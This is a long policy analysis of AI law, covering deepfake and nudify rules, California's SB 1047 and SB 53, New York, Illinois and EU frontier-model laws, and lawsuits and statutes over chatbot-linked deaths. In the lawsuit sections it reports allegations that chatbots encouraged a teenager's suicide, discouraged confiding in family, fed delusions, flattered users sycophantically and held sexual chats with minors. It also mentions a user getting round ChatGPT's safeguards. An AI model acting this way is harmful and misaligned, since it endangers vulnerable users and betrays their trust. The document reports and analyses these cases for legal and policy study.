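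The theory that the act covers nudify tools may not survive a legal challenge. The template letter, also published by the FTC (2026), gives both definitions of a covered platform but does not explain which one a nudify tool meets. Such a tool is not obviously a forum for users' content, and producing an image for one customer may not amount to making it "available" as the act intends. The letter also makes no formal finding that the recipient broke the law. Minnesota has banned nudification technology directly, and xAI sued to block that ban, as Masnick (2026) reports in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*.

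A limit on frontier training would also have been a poor remedy in practice. Beck infers from the number and kind of models on Strahler's phone that he looked for ones built to generate adult content rather than the products of the leading laboratories. Undressing a person in a photograph does not require a frontier model, so these tools would still work if frontier training stopped. This suggests that forecasters should ask whether a harm depends on frontier capability before they expect it to lead to limits on frontier training.

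### Objections to the removal duty

Critics have concentrated on the removal duty. Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery does serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". One concern is false requests. US copyright law has a similar system for removing pirated material, but it lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and penalises people who knowingly misrepresent their claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. Its removal duty also covers more than its crime does, because the exceptions for matters of public concern and for commercial images appear only in the criminal part. Someone could use a request to target an adult performer's lawful work or a news photograph that includes nudity.

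A supporter can reply that the signature, contact details and statement of good faith should discourage some abuse. The duty also covers only intimate images, so a request to remove an ordinary insult or a critical article is invalid on its face. Platforms have to comply "reasonably", so they can reject a request that is plainly false. These are fair points about political speech in general, but the safeguards protect the performer less, because the images are intimate and a moderator can't easily check consent in two days.

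This gives platforms a reason to remove lawful pictures. Suppose a platform thinks there is a one in ten chance that a request is valid and, if it is, a one in ten chance that the FTC would pursue the case. Leaving the picture up then carries an expected penalty of about $530. Taking it down carries almost no legal risk, because the act protects platforms that remove material in good faith based on facts that make a violation apparent, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A single picture earns a platform far less than $530, so a company that considers only money will remove it. Supporters might answer that removing too much is better than removing too little, since a wrongly deleted picture can be posted again while a fake nude of a child may spread too widely to be removed. Thorn (2025), a child-safety group that backed the act, stresses how difficult such fakes are to distinguish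 from real photos. Whether the benefit justifies the over-removal depends on how many lawful pictures are lost, and the act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or grant.

Congress exempted email from the Act but not encrypted messaging, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The operator therefore can't inspect a reported picture on its own servers or search for copies. Digital-rights groups fear that companies will comply by weakening encryption or scanning pictures on users' phones. Operators have some defence under the statute, because they need to look only for copies they know about and could argue that a private message is not "published" on a platform at all. But the official guidance lists messaging among the covered services. Apple and Meta, which both run encrypted messengers, received reminder letters, though no public enforcement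 so far has depended on encryption.

Finally, critics fear that the FTC will enforce the act selectively, since an administration could pursue platforms it dislikes and ignore friendly ones. The president has considerable influence over the agency, and Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The record is somewhat reassuring. Most of the large American platforms, including X, were among the fifteen companies that received letters, and the criminal cases concern conduct that few people would defend. But reminder letters take little effort to send, and the agency did not name the twelve nudify companies it warned. The first lawsuits will be better evidence, especially if several platforms face similar complaints and the FTC sues only one.

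## Bills on frontier models, a separate track since 2024

In the summer of 2024, while Congress was considering the TAKE IT DOWN Act, California legislators were debating SB 1047, a bill for the companies that train the largest AI models. The bill addressed possible future harms, not a death or fake image that had already occurred. According to a later analysis for members of the state Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its purpose was to prevent catastrophes that many experts had warned of. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) refer to weapons of mass destruction that future AI might help people to create, and name no victim. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, worked with three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill or campaign for it. One was the political arm of the Center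 for AI Safety, a non-profit whose 2023 statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The laws that later passed in California, New York and Illinois grew out of SB 1047, and the EU has comparable rules. All of them bind developers directly, so they could slow frontier training even if responses to injuries never do. That would happen only if they limit training itself, rather than just requiring companies to publish documents, report incidents and hire auditors.

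### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, adopt a written safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500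 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

After training, the developer had to assess the model before using it for anything beyond further training and evaluation. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for company work. This rule would have covered a model that a laboratory kept for writing its own code, whereas product rules generally do not cover internal use. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who could train a covered model and be able to shut down those customers' training runs.

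If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

On the four-grade scale, SB 1047 belongs under conditions on training. It set no maximum size and required no licence, and developers did not need an official to approve their protocols before they started. It would probably not have slowed training much in an ordinary year, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge could presumably have halted a run that began without a protocol. The bill also left "reasonable care" for the courts to interpret, which might have led a cautious developer to delay a release.

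### The veto, and the deepfake bills Newsom signed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had resisted the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

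Newsom had been signing other AI bills all month. Legislators had sent him 38, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), and the first eight he signed included measures on deepfake nudes, AI clones of celebrities and election tampering. Within a few weeks, he approved bills about existing harms and rejected one about a feared harm. Newsom (2024) drew this contrast himself in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, praising the legislature for responding to current risks such as deepfakes and noting that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks".

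Newsom's main objections to SB 1047 concerned its threshold and its disregard for how models were used. He argued that a threshold based on computing and cost would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, giving the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they did trivial work, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In effect, he was asking for regulation of deployment. He did not reject precaution altogether, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

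The 2024 comparison doesn't show that a bill needs victims to get signed, because the two sets of bills also differed in how heavy their duties were and who would pay for them. A law against fake nudes mostly burdens the people who make them and the sites that carry them, while SB 1047 threatened large penalties against companies that Newsom described as pioneers. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

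### SB 53 and the chatbot law, two weeks apart

The following year is a better test, because Newsom signed one law of each kind. After the veto he convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed many of its recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to protect users who express suicidal thoughts, among other duties.

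SB 53 and SB 243 came from different people. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) lists the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, as its only source. In an earlier analysis by the Legislature, also titled *SB 243*, Padilla begins his argument for the bill with a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot.

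The witnesses for SB 53 and SB 243 differed in the same way. Wiener brought Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action to a hearing on SB 53, according to a CalMatters transcript. Megan Garcia, the mother of the Florida teenager, testified for SB 243 at several hearings, according to Senator Padilla's office.

SB 243, the chatbot bill, met more opposition in the Senate than SB 53, despite the personal story behind it. The Senate approved SB 243 by 28 votes to 5 in June 2025, a week after approving SB 53 by 37 to 0, and all five senators who opposed SB 243 had voted for SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names Padilla among the supporters of Wiener's bill, and Wiener voted for Padilla's. The unanimous vote should be discounted somewhat because SB 53 then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener later added the duties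 to publish safety plans and report incidents. By September the Assembly had passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 and SB 243 by 59 to 1.

Opposition to SB 53 came mostly from business groups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended. They complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers, some of which, like China's DeepSeek, build powerful models. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto, and his expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

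Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly analysis, the company contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic had reason to describe a bill it supported favourably, but if the leading developers already did most of what SB 53 requires, the law is unlikely to have slowed them much.

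Legislators weakened SB 53 further through amendments, dropping an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept companies' assessments of risk from internal use out of public view and, for some types of incident, required companies to report only those that cause actual harm. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final changes (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Legislators also softened SB 243, removing a rule against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot.

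SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised in SB 1047, so the threshold alone can't have decided the veto. The main change was in what the bill imposed on companies above it. Newsom signed a frontier law in 2025 without needing an injury to prompt him, once legislators had removed the parts that developers most disliked. Two decisions by one governor are a small sample, and by 2025 he also had his experts' report to rely on, but they suggest that light duties helped the bill's chances more than victims would have.

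### What SB 53 asks of a developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

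When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's uses and, if the developer is large, on its risk assessments. It can publish the report on the day of release, with no waiting period. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

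SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable, but it does not prescribe safety standards or forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a developer promised in its framework to pause training when a model showed that it could design pathogens, breaking that promise would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer could first amend the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it.

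I would count SB 53 among the lighter "conditions on training", because a developer must publish something to release a model.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended law does not include that ban. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The table compares these laws with the two California measures and the EU's AI Act.

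| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release or internal use at unreasonable risk; audits | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million of revenue | Published framework; reports on new models; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
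| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | As SB 53 | As the RAISE Act, plus annual audits | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | Documentation, copyright policy, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

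The three state laws use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide.

Illinois went further than the others by requiring an independent audit every year, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, said in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company can do everything in its framework, pass its audit, and still release something risky. The technology industry group TechNet objected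 that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, would require large developers to have a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. This is a registration requirement, although its wording resembles a licence to train. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the state no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. A later legislature could turn the requirement into a real licence by adding conditions.

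OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. It passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, and most likely supported SB 315 because it requires much less. OpenAI also supported it because matching state laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones.

The EU's AI Act constrains training more than any of the state laws do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy must honor website owners' opt-outs from automated copying, which can keep some data out of training. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, possibly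 while training is still under way. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The act gives broader reasons than the American laws do. Its recitals mention weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also disinformation and discrimination. Its penalties are also larger, with a maximum fine of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model's availability in the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. But the act does not cap training or require permission to start a run, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A company shut out of Europe could keep training elsewhere with revenue from its other markets.

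All of these measures identify frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. This method becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an article on a 2025 Senate proposal to make release conditional on federal testing, notes. Genewein and colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the American threshold and just above the European one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. Even the disclosure requirements in these laws may not cover every leading model.

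### Where the two tracks meet

Some groups worked on both kinds of law. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, supported SB 53 in July 2025, according to the Assembly committee. SB 53 does little about the injuries the group usually campaigns on. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations would probably not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because the harm would not arise from a single incident. An ordinary harmful conversation is also not clearly one of the kinds of conduct the definition lists.

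Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, tried to close that gap with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined frontier duties with child-safety plans for chatbots. It would have required reports to the attorney general when a chatbot's behaviour led to a child's death or injury. The frontier half applied above 10^26 operations and forbade the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. But the child-safety half applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, and its duties concerned the chatbot, not the training run. SB 315 contains neither the child-safety half nor the ban on release.

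Utah's HB 286 (2026) used the same combination and would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote it with advice from AI experts and child-safety groups, according to his announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. A House committee backed it unanimously. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then called it "an unfixable bill" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), and it stalled on the House floor despite its child-protection provisions. Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* reported that bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing in the same session.

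By the summer of 2026, sponsors of frontier laws had begun to cite events as well as forecasts. At the signing of SB 315, Didech said the harms were no longer theoretical and mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. These examples may have helped win votes, and they mean that SB 315, unlike SB 1047, was motivated by both events and forecasts. They did not lead to stricter terms for training, since most of the law's duties come almost unchanged from SB 53, whose findings cite no injury.

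## Deaths linked to chatbots, in court and before regulators

The frontier laws hardly apply when a chatbot conversation ends in one person's death, so bereaved families have used much older law to sue chatbot companies for selling defective products, acting negligently and misleading customers. These lawsuits could affect how models are developed more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, because a family can argue that a developer tested its model badly, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct.

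### The deaths and the companies' answers

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks confiding in "Eliza", a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot, but no court has tested that belief. The company behind Chai changed the app so that it directed at-risk users to help. Eliza ran on a version of GPT-J, a free model much smaller than the leading ones, so this case, like the school deepfakes, did not depend on frontier capability.

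Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to invented characters, and he spoke mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations that he became addicted within months and that characters held sexual conversations with him. In his last exchange with a character, he wrote of coming home to it, and it encouraged him. Neither mentioned death, so a filter that looked for explicit statements could easily have missed the danger.

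Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated OpenAI's terms by evading ChatGPT's safeguards, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years.

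Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025. Counting Raine, five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Later plaintiffs have blamed ChatGPT for other kinds of death. One couple sued over its advice on epilepsy medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*), and another plaintiff over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied in the shooting case that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

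On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan (AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*). He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Jonathan into delusions and encouraged him to plan a mass-casualty attack. Google told Axios that Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis line several times, and conceded that AI models "are not perfect" (*Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*).

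### What research can say about cause

OpenAI and Google do not deny that these conversations took place, but they dispute that the conversations caused the deaths. Research can't yet settle the question. The plaintiffs' motion published with *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, puts ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people worldwide, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people will die whatever the chatbot replies, so a list of deaths cannot show how many would have lived without the chatbot.

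Researchers cannot ethically expose vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot, so they measure milder outcomes. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. There is also some evidence of benefit. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it is no stronger as evidence of causation than the lawsuits are.

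Chat logs are more informative about a single case. They can show that a chatbot missed a warning, repeated a delusion or advised secrecy, but not what the person would have done without it. Setzer's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about Character.AI, blamed social media. His parents had confiscated his phone days before he died. Any of these might have contributed. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after three months of talking to ChatGPT, has a stronger argument against other causes. Their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. But police often can't explain a suicide.

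A jury in a civil case has to find only that the chatbot more likely than not contributed substantially to the death, which doesn't require scientific certainty. Legislators needed even less proof, and passed the first chatbot statutes before any jury had decided the question.

### What a family has to prove

Most of the lawsuits combine four legal theories, and Garcia used all of them.

| Theory | What the family must show | Garcia's version |
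|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The chatbot is a product, and a dangerous flaw in its design caused the death. Carelessness need not be proved | The app did not confirm ages, and its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the death | She would have kept her son off the app had she known |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the death | The company knew the risks and released the app anyway |
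| Deceptive practice | The company misled customers, who suffered a loss as a result | Characters insisted they were real people, and some claimed to be licensed therapists |

Negligence is the legal theory that best shows whether liability reaches training. A company normally has no duty to prevent a stranger's suicide, but Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged one because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and could control it. The duty began with deployment, as the Garante's power over OpenAI did in Italy. A laboratory would seldom owe such a duty for a model it trained but never released.

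Some families also argue that the company broke a law meant to protect people like the victim, which can by itself establish negligence. Four of the early California cases rely on the state's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Newer chatbot statutes give plaintiffs another option. On 4 November 2026, the family of a 13-year-old sued Google, alleging that Gemini had helped her plan her suicide, and included a claim under California's SB 243 (EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026)).

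### Section 230, free speech and the Garcia ruling

Two defences have long protected internet and media companies from suits of this kind. One is Section 230, which covers only what users post, whereas a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. This distinction is less clear for Character.AI than for ChatGPT because users write the descriptions of many characters, although Garcia alleged that the characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

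In March 2026, a federal court in California addressed whether Section 230 covers AI-generated material. The case, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerned fraudulent advertisements that Meta's AI tools had altered. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, states that Section 230 does not cover new material that a model produces. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that the ruling's importance depends on whether other courts follow it.

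The First Amendment is the stronger defence. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* points out that courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that a film, game or song drove someone to violence or suicide. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was also speech, which users had a right to receive. Judge Conway agreed in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides.

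The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The criticism is fair in that she put off the hardest question, but she was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. She did not find that Character.AI had caused the death or that chatbot output lacks constitutional protection, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

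Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. That distinction allowed most of the case to proceed, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because a character's stutter, for example, is both a design choice and part of what the character says. A higher court could well have drawn the line elsewhere. Conway dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was not directed at the mother.

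Conway's ruling on Google came closest to affecting how models are trained. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But the app's founders had built a similar model while working at Google. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model originated there and that Google had supplied the specialised chips the app needed. Conway held that, if these allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for ading Character.AI's wrongdoing. Other courts could apply the same reasoning to a developer that sells its model to a careless operator. The developer would then have reason to vet customers and insist on safeguards, but little reason to train smaller models.

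### Settlements and pending cases

No jury decided these questions in Garcia's case. On 7 January 2026 she agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (ABC 17 News). The parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement left her lawyers with a favourable early ruling to cite but no verdict, and the companies avoided an appeal whose outcome was uncertain.

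The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve ChatGPT cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, but Matthew Raine had opposed it, presumably because his case was the oldest and he had the most to lose from delay. The group later grew to 19 cases (Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*), and lawyers expect the Habib case to join it. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a death.

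States have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI, and Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. A state suing for deception may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case.

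### Congress, the FTC and the attorneys general

Politicians responded as quickly to a leaked Meta document as they had to the deaths. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes and said it had removed them (Chalfant, 2025, *Uncommon bonds*). Senator Brian Schatz led a bipartisan letter urging Meta to stop targeting ads at minors and to refer troubled users to mental health services. Within two weeks of the report, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children.

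On 11 September the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, use personal data, and test for harm before and after release. Testing before release is part of development, but the orders did not require the companies to change any of their practices.

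Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee five days later. Garcia (2025) told senators that the companies could have designed their products differently. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed banning companion chatbots for minors or requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and he wanted families to be able to sue. He did not propose limits on training.

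The attorneys general have come closer to addressing how models are developed. In December 2025 a coalition led by Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia wrote to companies asking them to test models before release for delusional replies and for sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with users even when that may harm them. The coalition also asked them to let independent auditors examine the models. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* described the letter as putting "the A.I. giants on notice", though it was not legally binding. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena, which can compel a company to comply, for records on sycophancy, engagement and the treatment of minors (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating,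 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

### Whether a court could reach training

The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google presented new Gemini models. The Washington Post provided some independent support in July 2024, when it reported that employees had complained of a one-week testing schedule. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. But those tests were meant to detect catastrophic dangers, and a longer schedule might not have revealed how the model would respond to a despairing teenager over several months. OpenAI made a more relevant admission on the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

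Other plaintiffs make similar claims. The family in *Emma v. Google* alleges that executives knew a Gemini model released in December 2025 was the company's most dangerous yet, but rushed it out to catch up with competitors. The eight states accuse OpenAI of testing too little between releases. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which seems to stem from a security incident rather than a death.

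If juries accepted these claims, developers would have good reason to test longer before release. That would delay products and their revenue, but the main training run would already be over, and the developer could start training a successor while the tests continued. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that the lawsuits could lead to mandatory tests for specific harms before deployment. He admitted that such tests would be narrower than some advocates want.

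Plaintiffs have mostly asked courts to order changes to the product. The Raines asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, and independent audits. Kentucky wants an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). The order the Raines want would affect training only if OpenAI complied through new post-training.

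Claims about data have more potential to affect training. In 2022, a settlement with the FTC required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. A similar order covering a frontier model would refute the claim that responses to harm have not reached frontier training. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had used her son's data to improve its models, and Conway let that claim proceed. But she rejected the theory that Google owed anything just for gaining access to models trained on users' data, because the benefit was too indirect. In October 2026, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, which could raise the issue again. If they win, the court could order something much milder than deletion, such as excluding children's chats from future training.

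Damages would have to be very large to affect training budgets. Nineteen verdicts of $50 million each would cost OpenAI $950 million, about 0.1% of the nearly $1 trillion valuation it could reach in its planned share sale. This comparison understates the burden because a company can't spend its valuation, and thousands of further claims would raise the total. But the deaths have so far led to private settlements and pending cases, so their grade is "indirect" at most.

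## State laws on companion chatbots, 2025 and 2026

While lawsuits over chatbot deaths were in court, state legislators passed laws on how chatbots converse with users. New York enacted the first such law on 9 May 2025, California followed with SB 243 that October, and by September 2026 twelve states had one. The laws cover companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Each state defines the term differently, and the definition determines whether a law covers only apps such as Replika or also general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that train frontier models mostly sell general assistants, so a narrow definition can leave them out.

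### Notices and crisis lines in New York and California

New York requires companies that provide AI companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. The companies must also regularly tell users that they are not communicating with a human, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 5 November 2025. The law has no special rules for children.

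This law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the seller of a general assistant could argue that the assistant is exempt even if many users confide in it.

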